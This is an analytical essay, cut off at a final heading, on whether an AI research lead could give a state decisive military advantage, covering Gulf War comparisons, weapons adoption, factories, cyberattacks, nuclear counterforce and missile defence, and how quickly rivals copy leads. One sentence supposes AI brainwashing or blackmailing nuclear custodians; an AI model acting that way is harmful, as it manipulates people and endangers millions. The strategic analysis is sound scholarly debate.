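Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if AI packs decades of progress into a few years, a state one to three years ahead in AI could have as decisive a military advantage as the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition drove it out of Kuwait in a hundred hours of ground fighting after weeks of bombing. Aschenbrenner gives the coalition's dead as 292 and Iraq's as 20,000 to 50,000. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, sensors, early stealth aircraft and tank sights.

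Arguments like this assume that great economic and technological superiority translates into military superiority, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle examined how far this was true in Iraq. He noted that even coalition units with older tanks or thinly armoured vehicles lost very few men. Superior equipment could not fully explain their low losses.

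Biddle's explanation was that the coalition's technology let it exploit Iraqi mistakes. Iraq's Republican Guard, its best troops, often piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. American shells went straight through the sand, and the piles showed gunners where to aim. The Iraqis also posted too few lookouts, so American tanks with thermal sights could surprise them in blowing sand. Biddle drew on computer simulations of one such battle, 73 Easting, that changed one condition at a time. American losses rose sharply when the Americans lost their technical advantages, and also when they kept those advantages but the Iraqis avoided their worst errors.

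Biddle's account fits the evidence better, because it explains why units with very different equipment did equally well. It also implies that the same technological lead would have helped much less against a skilled enemy. But he relied heavily on simulations of a single battle, and the technology contributed to Iraq's errors. After more than five weeks of bombing, an army will find it hard to rehearse, move supplies or keep lookouts in the open.

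A much wider technological gap might also make skill matter little. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost 48 men. Better tactics would have saved many Sudanese lives but probably would not have prevented their defeat. Aschenbrenner's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a lead of a century than for the 20 to 30 years in his example.

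He also measures the wrong gap for a state planning a research programme. Most of Iraq's tanks were designs from the 1950s and 1960s, while the main American tank had entered service in the 1980s. That gap was between equipment already in service, and the Americans had already built theirs and spent years training with it. A state that gained 30 baseline-years in its laboratories would not have that kind of lead until it had also produced the new weapons and trained its forces to use them. An article from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, noted that many front-line American systems were still upgraded versions of those used in the Gulf almost thirty years before.

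A weaker army can also choose to fight differently. *Winning Without Technological Advantage*, from the British defence institute RUSI, grew out of a Ministry of Defence study of how British forces might cope with inferior technology. It considers greater numbers, a higher tolerance for casualties, and ways of fighting that make the enemy's advantages irrelevant. Iraq, by contrast, parked its armour in open desert, where the coalition's sensors and guided weapons worked best.

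### Learning to use new equipment

More researchers can supply a military with more new technology, but they do less to help it put that technology to use, because armed forces have to change their training, ranks and budgets before a new weapon is much use. Richard Danzig, the former Secretary of the Navy, compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." Australia's defence organisation plans for this by counting equipment as only one input to capability, along with people, training and supplies, as The Strategist's *R&D, too, is a fundamental input for defence capability* (2025) explains.

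Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military innovation may be hard to adopt because it costs more than a state can afford or because it requires more change than the armed forces will accept. Aircraft carriers required both heavy spending and major change. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but it put naval aircraft under the air force for most of the next two decades. Japan and the United States entered the Second World War with stronger carrier forces. More naval architects would have helped Britain little, since it had invented the carrier and could already build it.

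Organisations with no researchers can adopt a technology quickly if they are free to experiment. Mexican drug cartels made 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, according to figures in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). Kempkey and colleagues argue that people learn from conflict how to use technology in real conditions, avoid countermeasures and fit it into existing tactics. Even very able researchers cannot easily gain that knowledge in a laboratory.

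Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect the most important technologies to take the longest to adopt. Their *Engines of Power* (2021) examines electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves many activities across an economy. They argue that such technologies transform armed forces over decades and in many small ways, and that states with a broad civilian industry skilled in the technology gain most. Electricity changed communications, ship design and gunnery, for example, but each change needed its own equipment and specialists. A state that hid its researchers in a military programme could miss most of this benefit.

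AI researchers might help a military adopt new weapons and tactics a little faster. They could run thousands of war games to test new tactics, write the manuals and tutor every recruit. If AI also operated the weapons, a software update could deliver a new tactic to a whole fleet of drones without retraining pilots. But commanders would first have to trust the machines, and it is reasonable for them to be cautious about machines that nobody has seen in combat.

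### Factories

Even a familiar weapon takes time to produce in quantity. The United States was making about 14,000 of its standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and about 40,000 a month by the autumn of 2024. The shell needed no new research and the money was available, but new production lines needed machines, explosives and trained workers. American shipyards have had even less success with attack submarines, delivering little more than one a year in recent years against a target of two.

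Researchers who could automate the factories would be working directly on this limit. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how that might happen. AI systems would first make factories more productive by directing each human worker step by step. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots and factories. This would create a feedback loop, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the stock of robots might double in about a year at first and faster later. In a more speculative final stage, machines that build things at the molecular scale would reproduce faster still.

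A state that wanted to make a hundred times as many undersea detectors as it does now would have to double its output almost seven times. At one doubling a year, that would take about seven years, which is quick for heavy industry but not sudden. Existing factories would also have to build the first robots, and the supply of motors, chips, metals or electricity for the robots could limit how fast output grows.

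The countries with the most researchers might not start with the most factories. In 2024 Chinese firms installed about 295,000 industrial robots and American firms about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If American installations doubled every year, they would match China's in about three years, assuming China's stayed constant. Davidson and Hadshar's argument gives good reason to doubt that today's factories are a permanent limit, but a state that needs its weapons within two or three years would still be limited by them.

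### Cyber operations and other software

Cyberweapons don't have to be built in a factory. Once programmers have written one, a state can copy it for almost nothing and send it anywhere with a connection. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 programs that exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers. They found that experts needed a median of 22 days to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working program. The average defence programme takes about 200 times as long to deliver its first equipment. Researchers do nearly all the work on a cyberweapon, so adding researchers should speed it up more than it would speed up building a submarine.

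The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how well AI systems do cyber tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that models completed apprentice-level tasks 50 per cent of the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete some tasks that usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Developers have released stronger models since. These scores measure how models perform under test conditions, not their military effect.

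After finding a flaw, a state planning a cyberattack still has to get into the right network, learn how the equipment there behaves and stay hidden until it is ready to act. The hackers who cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. Engineers restored power within about six hours by operating switches manually. Faster researchers could have shortened the preparation. To keep the power off, the attackers would have had to break equipment that takes months to replace, or attack again after every repair.

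Software could also improve military planning without a factory. Pruet and colleagues describe moves that look attractive until an opponent's reply several steps later, such as a change of supply routes that leaves an army exposed. Suppose one side's software can reliably look ten steps ahead and the other's only six. The first side can set a trap that closes at the eighth step, and the second will walk into it. The advantage would appear suddenly, as soon as only one side could see past the trap. But armies have to carry out the plan with the fuel, vehicles and troops they already have, and a real opponent does not always make the move the software predicts.

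## Whether a research lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A state could use its discoveries to build the best-equipped armed forces in the world and still not dare to attack a nuclear-armed rival. If the rival has second-strike capability, it can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Winning every battle would not keep the attacker safe, because nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s that this was new.

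The value of any research lead depends on whether nuclear deterrence holds. According to a commentary from LawAI, a think tank, the first state to build AGI will not rule the world if deterrence remains intact, and if AGI breaks deterrence, the danger is grave whoever wins the race. The same reasoning applies to a state whose researchers are clones or emulations.

### North Korea and its rivals

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate how nuclear weapons protect a state. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet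 it cannot safely invade and has been unable to make the Kim family give up its weapons.

Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. For example, Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him.

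North Korea is an imperfect test of this argument because nuclear weapons are not its only protection. Nobody invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. China has had a treaty obligation to defend it since 1961, and North Korea has long-range artillery that can shell Seoul, which Anderson and Press (2025) call its "other deterrent" in *Lost Seoul?*. The case shows that a small nuclear state can survive beside much larger enemies, but not how much of its safety comes from the bomb.

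In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but that the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

A state could escape retaliation by destroying its rival's weapons before launch, intercepting them after launch, or blocking the launch order. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces "counterforce", or a "splendid first strike" if it destroys all of them.

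The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons to prevent their use, is becoming much easier. States have protected their weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them in submarines or on trucks, and having so many that some should survive. More accurate missiles have made silos less protective, better sensors make hiding harder, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.

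Their clearest evidence is that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017. The table shows what this would mean for 200 silos if each warhead's success were independent of the others.

| Warheads per silo | Silos left at 9% | Silos left at 90% | Chance of destroying all 200 at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
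| 1 | 182 | 20 | Almost none |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82% |

The defender could still launch its missiles when its sensors detected an attack, so the attack would hit empty silos. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) notes that submarine missiles on low, flat paths could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which leaves the defender very little time to decide whether to launch.

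Hidden weapons are harder to attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press expect a modern search to do better because the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also found that the ability to attack mobile nuclear forces was growing.

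Submarines matter most, since Pruet and colleagues say three NATO countries and Russia rely on them for deterrence. Lieber and Press point out that at times in the Cold War the US Navy followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. But Winter-Levy attributes much of that success to the Soviet boats being noisy and having to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines are quieter and have direct access to two oceans. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking these submarines were becoming vulnerable.

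A large research workforce might supply that basis. Pimpale suggests using radar satellites to detect a moving submarine's surface wake, though this works only in certain conditions. Satellite lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow each one. Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), imagining millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance".

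### Stopping missiles and orders

Missile defence has usually been uneconomical because an interceptor costs more than the missile it is meant to stop. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, it would cost less than the missile. Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

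More interceptors would help a defence a great deal. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a defence had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only 13 per cent. If the defence instead fired four interceptors at every warhead, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and the interceptors failed independently, the chance of stopping all 200 would rise to 98 per cent. They probably would not fail independently, since a decoy that fools one interceptor is likely to fool the other three.

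The remaining route is to disable the computers and communications through which leaders order a launch. A workforce of excellent programmers might do this without warning. Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before technicians restored the links. Some states have also planned for their forces losing contact with leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

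### Fearon's reply

Fearon doubts that any of these routes would work against a state that prepared properly, even if the attacker had superintelligent AI and the defender had none. He says a defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use random codes printed on paper. It can also build decoys, keep bombers in the air or move its submarines. One of his colleagues suggested putting the submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them, although satellites would have a much smaller area to search. Winter-Levy adds that a navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

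A defender can also act at random. If a commander chooses a submarine's route by tossing coins in private, no amount of intelligence can predict it, because the attacker doesn't know how the coins landed. Missiles that change course at random are harder to intercept for the same reason. But randomness only defeats prediction, and a sensor that can follow a submarine all the time does not need to predict its route.

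A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a state can deliver a nuclear bomb by other means. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances to a coastal city. Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities along drug-trafficking routes, and he notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Smuggling nuclear bombs is plausible but extremely dangerous, since police could find one during a crisis, or thieves could find one at any time.

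He next argues that a splendid first strike would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working as planned, and on combining faint signals from many sources into one accurate picture. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining these signals, called sensor fusion, may be computationally intractable, meaning that even a quantum computer could not do it in a useful time. Geist and Alvin Moon published a preliminary framework in 2025 for identifying what even a superintelligent computer could not do because of physics and computational complexity.

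Results about intractability usually apply to the hardest versions of a problem or to guaranteeing an exact answer, so an attacker could still get good approximate answers in the case it faced. Geist's argument is stronger when combined with the facts that a few errors would ruin the attack and that a defender can cheaply cause more. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection and so become a "fog of war machine".

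Finally, nobody could rehearse the whole attack. An airline can improve a complicated system over millions of flights, but an attacker would have to get everything right the first time, against an enemy trying to interfere. Simulations would depend on assumptions that nobody could check.

Fearon concedes one exception. He offers no countermeasure if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he thinks this is fanciful.

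### The chance of finding everything

An attacker needs very reliable sensors to find all of a defender's nuclear forces. Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker finds each submarine with probability 0.95 and each launcher with probability 0.99. If every search is independent, the attacker has about a 22 percent chance of finding them all.

1. The chance of finding all ten submarines is 0.95^10, or 60 per cent.
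2. The chance of finding all 100 launchers is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent.
3. The chance of doing both is 0.60 × 0.37, or 22 per cent.

To raise its chance of finding every submarine and launcher to 90 per cent, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.995 of finding each submarine and 0.9995 of finding each launcher. These figures are generous to the attacker because it would also have to destroy everything it had found at almost the same moment.

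In practice, the searches would not be independent, because Pimpale's radar satellites would look for both submarines and launchers. The attacker would tend to find nearly all the weapons or miss many of them. In the table, the satellites work well nine times in ten, and the defender fools them the rest of the time. The average chance of finding each weapon is the same as before.

| | Satellites work (90%) | Satellites fooled (10%) | Overall |
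|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding each submarine | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Chance of finding each launcher | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.99 |
| Chance of finding everything | 82% | Almost none | 74% |
| Average number missed | 0.1 submarines, 0.1 launchers | 4 submarines, 9 launchers | 0.5 submarines, 1 launcher |

Correlation therefore raises the chance of complete success from 22 to 74 per cent. If everything depended on a single cause, the chance could reach 95 per cent. But failure also becomes much worse, because an attacker whose satellites had been fooled would face about four submarines instead of one or none. Missile defence might deal with one damaged launcher, but probably not with four submarines each carrying up to 200 warheads.

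The chance of success a leader would need before attacking depends on the alternative. According to NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, some strategists believe that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. That seems right for a leader who is at peace and can remain so. But a leader convinced that the other side was about to strike might accept a one-in-twenty chance of losing several cities.

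### Small arsenals

Fearon's argument is much stronger for Russia than for a state with few weapons. Britain has four missile submarines and normally keeps one at sea. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding any given submarine at sea would need to find only that one, because it would already know where the ports were. It would also have to consider Britain's alliance with the United States.

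North Korea is more exposed. If it had 20 mobile launchers and the attacker found each with probability 0.99, the chance of finding all of them would be 82 per cent. Any launcher that escaped would carry few warheads, so missile defence would have fewer to intercept. Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate the power of nuclear weapons, but it may be one of the first countries to lose their protection. He does say that the protection depends on North Korea keeping its forces able to survive an attack. Lieber and Press expect this to become hard for weaker countries, while the strongest should still be able to protect their weapons.

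### Rebuilding too slowly

Countermeasures work only if the defender has time to adopt them. The defender could put more submarines to sea within weeks and build simple decoys within months, but new submarines would take years to build. Fearon accepts that a defender might be slow for political or organisational reasons, but he does not examine what would happen if the attacker could keep improving faster than the defender could respond.

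Pimpale considers a lagging state that spends $10 billion on 10,000 more missiles at $1 million each. For $4 billion, the leader could buy four interceptors for each new missile, at $100,000 per interceptor. The lagging state would fall further behind even if the two had equal budgets.

Pimpale's prices are only an illustration, and his evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is weak. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between half and a third of what they are now. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that cheaper engineering would lower the price of components too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than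 $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But companies would still have to pay for metal, propellant, welding and tests.

The attacker also needs time. A constellation of satellites or tens of thousands of interceptors would take years to launch, and the defender could watch them go up. A software attack on command systems would give much less warning, so a state that fears a sudden breakthrough should protect those systems first. Lalwani says that a very rapid improvement in AI could change the conclusions she and Winter-Levy reached about deterrence, because their argument assumes that states have time to respond to each other's moves.

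### Pressure short of invasion

Nuclear weapons have never deterred every kind of attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. In each case the nuclear power fought back with conventional weapons, because the loss was not serious enough to justify nuclear war.

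A state with a large research lead could act against a nuclear rival in ways too limited to provoke a nuclear response. Fearon expects that better weapons might let it take marginal territory from a nuclear power, and accepts that AI could create new ways of harming another country's population from a distance. The leading state might sabotage power stations, blockade trade or disable satellites, stopping each time before the damage became intolerable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, describes a more ambitious version in which the attacker disarms its rival in steps so small that no single one seems worth a nuclear response. Its author thinks a disarming strike might be possible for a state with a large technological lead, but that the state could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk.

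Fearon answers that the target can raise the risk of nuclear war at any step, and that the side with more at stake will usually be willing to accept more risk. This threat protects a government's survival better than it protects a distant island or a share of world trade. The target also has to decide when a series of small losses has become a threat to its survival, and a skilled opponent would try to make that decision as hard as possible. A research lead could therefore give a state a great deal of influence over nuclear powers without giving it control over them, which would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage.

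### What leaders would believe

Whether a disarming strike would work is a separate question from whether leaders think it would. Lalwani expects that an American president would have doubts if officials told him that an AI system knew, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

Testing could remove some doubts about whether a system can find the enemy's nuclear forces. A navy could send its own submarines to the positions the system gave and see whether the enemy's were there. If the system was right in all 100 checks, the navy could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of finding all ten submarines would be 74 per cent, and the chance of finding all 100 launchers would be 5 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of finding all the launchers would require an error rate of 0.05 per cent, and the attacker would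 need about 6,000 checks without a mistake to be equally confident of that. Even then, the system might be less accurate in a war, because the enemy might behave differently.

Some leaders may not be careful enough to see this problem. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. More accurate missiles might also make an attack seem more acceptable, because they could destroy silos with much smaller nuclear explosions. Pimpale estimates that such a strike would kill tens of thousands of people, whereas Cold War planners expected tens of millions of deaths. The lower estimate applies only if nothing survives to retaliate.

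Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. In such a crisis, the defender's beliefs matter as much as the attacker's. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to use their weapons, and the same fear could lead a state to attack years earlier, before its rival's research had produced results.

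A state that could disarm its rival would also find it hard to use that ability as a threat. To be believed, it would have to show that it knew where the rival's submarines were. The most convincing proof would be a list of their positions, but the rival would then learn that its methods of hiding had failed and have time to change them.

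## How long a research lead would last

A state that pulls ahead in research has to use its lead before rivals catch up. They can steal its results, read what it publishes, hire its staff, take its products apart, or make the same discoveries themselves. The lead lasts longer when these methods are slow.

### How followers catch up

Reading published results is the easiest way for a rival to catch up, and sometimes the rival only needs to learn that something works. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, an AI model that reasons at length before answering, with a graph showing that it did better when it used more computing power. Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

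Reverse engineering once worked very well for weapons. In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's ships were British-built. Its engineers bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them. By 1913 Japan had two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts, as Gilli and Gilli recount in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Hiring foreign experts also used to transfer more knowledge than it does now. An inventor like Nikola Tesla could take a technology abroad in his head, but more than 6,000 engineers have worked on the F-35 fighter, and each knows only a fraction of it.

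Whether a rival can rediscover a secret depends on what kind it is. Pruet and colleagues call facts about people, such as what ministers said about a war plan, "social secrets". These stay hidden as long as security is good and human behaviour is hard to predict. "Technological secrets" concern the physical world or methods such as algorithms, and anyone clever enough can find them without spying. For example, in the early 1970s mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret, but American researchers invented it independently and published it a few years later.

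A vast research workforce would therefore shorten the life of technological secrets. If researchers would ordinarily need 50 years to rediscover something, a rival working ten times as fast would need five. Social secrets, such as what a government decided behind closed doors, are safer, although Pruet and colleagues think AI might eventually work out roughly what was decided.

### A simple model of the gap

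The gap between two states, measured in baseline-years, changes each year as follows:

change in gap = leader's speed − follower's speed − (copying rate × gap)

The copying rate is the share of the gap that the follower closes by copying each year. Suppose the leader makes 10 baseline-years of progress a year, the follower makes 1 on its own, and the follower copies half the gap each year:

1. In the first year the gap grows from nothing to 10 − 1, or 9 baseline-years.
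2. In the second year the follower copies half of that, so the gap grows by only 4.5, to 13.5.
3. The gap settles at 18, where copying half of it closes 9 baseline-years a year and cancels the leader's advantage in speed.

The leader makes 10 baseline-years of progress each calendar year, so a gap of 18 baseline-years puts the follower 1.8 calendar years behind. Without copying, the gap would grow by 9 baseline-years every calendar year and reach 90 after a decade.

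| Share of gap copied each year | Gap settles at (baseline-years) | Follower's delay (calendar years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never, grows by 9 a year | Never settles, grows by 0.9 a year |
| 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 25% | 36 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |

By adding researchers, the leader can widen the technological gap, but it cannot lengthen the delay much. If the leader did 100 baseline-years of research a year and the follower copied half the gap each year, the gap would settle at 198 baseline-years, but the follower would still be just under two years behind. Better secrecy would lengthen the delay because the follower would copy less of the gap each year.

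A delay of 1.8 years is short compared with the 12 years a major weapons programme takes. If both states needed 12 years to turn a discovery into a weapon, the leader would have each new weapon 1.8 years before the follower. If the follower needed only 10 years, it would have the weapon about two months before the leader.

The model assumes that the follower copies more each year as the gap grows, without limit. But a follower needs laboratories, factories and trained people to use what it copies. If it could absorb no more than 5 baseline-years of discoveries a year, the gap would reach about 45 baseline-years after ten years and keep growing by 4 a year.

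### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project with a British team, passed technical information to a Soviet courier. This information, together with material from other spies, helped Soviet scientists build what MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* calls "effectively a copy" of the American design.

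History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* conservatively estimates that Fuchs's information saved the Soviet Union two years, and Babel's *The first nuclear bomb of the USSR was a copy* says at least three. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Espionage therefore probably shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four. Spying could not shorten it further because Soviet engineers still had to obtain uranium and build reactors.

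Only weeks before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American intelligence had given mid-1953 as the most likely date, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. *Klaus Fuchs*, a review in the London Review of Books, reports that the news stunned people in Britain who had believed that Stalin first heard of the bomb from President Truman in 1945. A state with a research lead can easily overestimate how long it will last when it doesn't know what its rivals have already stolen.

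The United States gained less power from its monopoly on atomic bombs than one might expect, partly because it had so few. According to declassified figures, it had 2 in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

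American leaders were also reluctant to start another war after sending most of their soldiers home. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, the United States supplied the city by air instead of fighting. But a state that could produce hundreds of atomic bombs in its first year would have been in a much stronger position. The case is good evidence against relying on a new weapon before the factories are ready, but weaker evidence about a lead that also covers manufacturing.

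### Why modern weapons are harder to copy

Germany took only three to five years to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made earlier ones obsolete. Gilli and Gilli contrast this with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. They judged China's aircraft still inferior twenty years after its programme began. Yet China had more foreign investment than Germany had and far more access to foreign technology. Its military budget also grew by 920 per cent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's only doubled between 1890 and 1916.

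"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that weapons have become harder to copy because they are more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Small errors also matter, since three screws protruding by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. A state that steals a design therefore needs specialised factories and laboratories to use it. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them.

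Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. Even the United States lost some of its own. When it needed more Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material, it had few records and most of the experts had left. Reproducing the material took ten years and more than $90 million.

Robert Farley, who debated these claims with Gilli and Gilli, objects in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that many militarily important technologies, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master than stealth. China's overall record supports him. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but agrees that advanced systems are hard to copy.

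Gilli and Gilli argue in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that second place may be worth little in stealth, because a small flaw can reveal an aircraft. They note that Russia and China had examined the wreck of an F-117 lost over Serbia in the 1990s. But their assessment of Chinese fighters predates December 2024, when people in China filmed a new tailless combat aircraft in flight, three months before the United States chose a company to build its next fighter. The flight suggests that the gap was not permanent, though it does not prove that China has caught up.

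The comparison also rests on only two cases, and Germany was already one of the world's leading producers of steel and chemicals when it copied *Dreadnought*. The argument about complexity is convincing for aircraft and submarines, but it applies less well to AI researchers, whose experience is stored in files. A spy who copied an AI system and its working notes would get much of the know-how that human engineers keep in their heads, though not the factories.

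### How far behind rival AI models were in 2026

Researchers can measure the AI gap between the United States and China by asking how long ago the leading American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained models for others to download and run.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the UK AI Security Institute had found a smaller lag for leading Chinese open-weight models. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collected estimates from the open-source software developer Mozilla and from Epoch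 AI, and suggested the lag might grow.

| Estimate in 2026 | Models compared with the American frontier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open-weight models | 4–7, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September | Open-weight models | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3, compared with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 |
| Tom's Hardware, November | Chinese models | Possibly up to 9 |

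It is uncertain whether the gap is widening, steady or narrowing. CAISI found that it was widening, but The Decoder points out that an independent index showed it holding steady. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on one set of tests and Anthropic's scored 83.4. On a different index in November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. Percentage gaps depend heavily on how hard the tests are, so the estimates in months are more useful. Those estimates all describe released models, and companies may have better ones in private use.

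A short lag is not enough to tell how much the follower is copying. In the model of the gap, a follower would stay six months behind if its own research ran at half the leader's speed and its copying rate was 100 per cent a year, or if its research ran at 90 per cent of the leader's speed and its copying rate was only 20 per cent a year. Chinese companies may copy through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, though several deny that their progress depends on it. Tom's Hardware attributes the possible widening of the gap partly to better defences against distillation. But American rules also made it harder to rent advanced chips, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

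A state with access to a model still needs the computing power to run many copies of it. The developer Zhipu AI reportedly delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. If a follower stole the leader's AI researcher but had only one-fifth of the leader's computing power, the leader's research would still be 3.3 times as fast at λ = 0.75. If the leader made 10 baseline-years of progress a year, the theft would raise the follower's own progress from 1 baseline-year a year to about 3, and the gap would settle at 14 baseline-years instead of 18.

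### Whether a lead could compound

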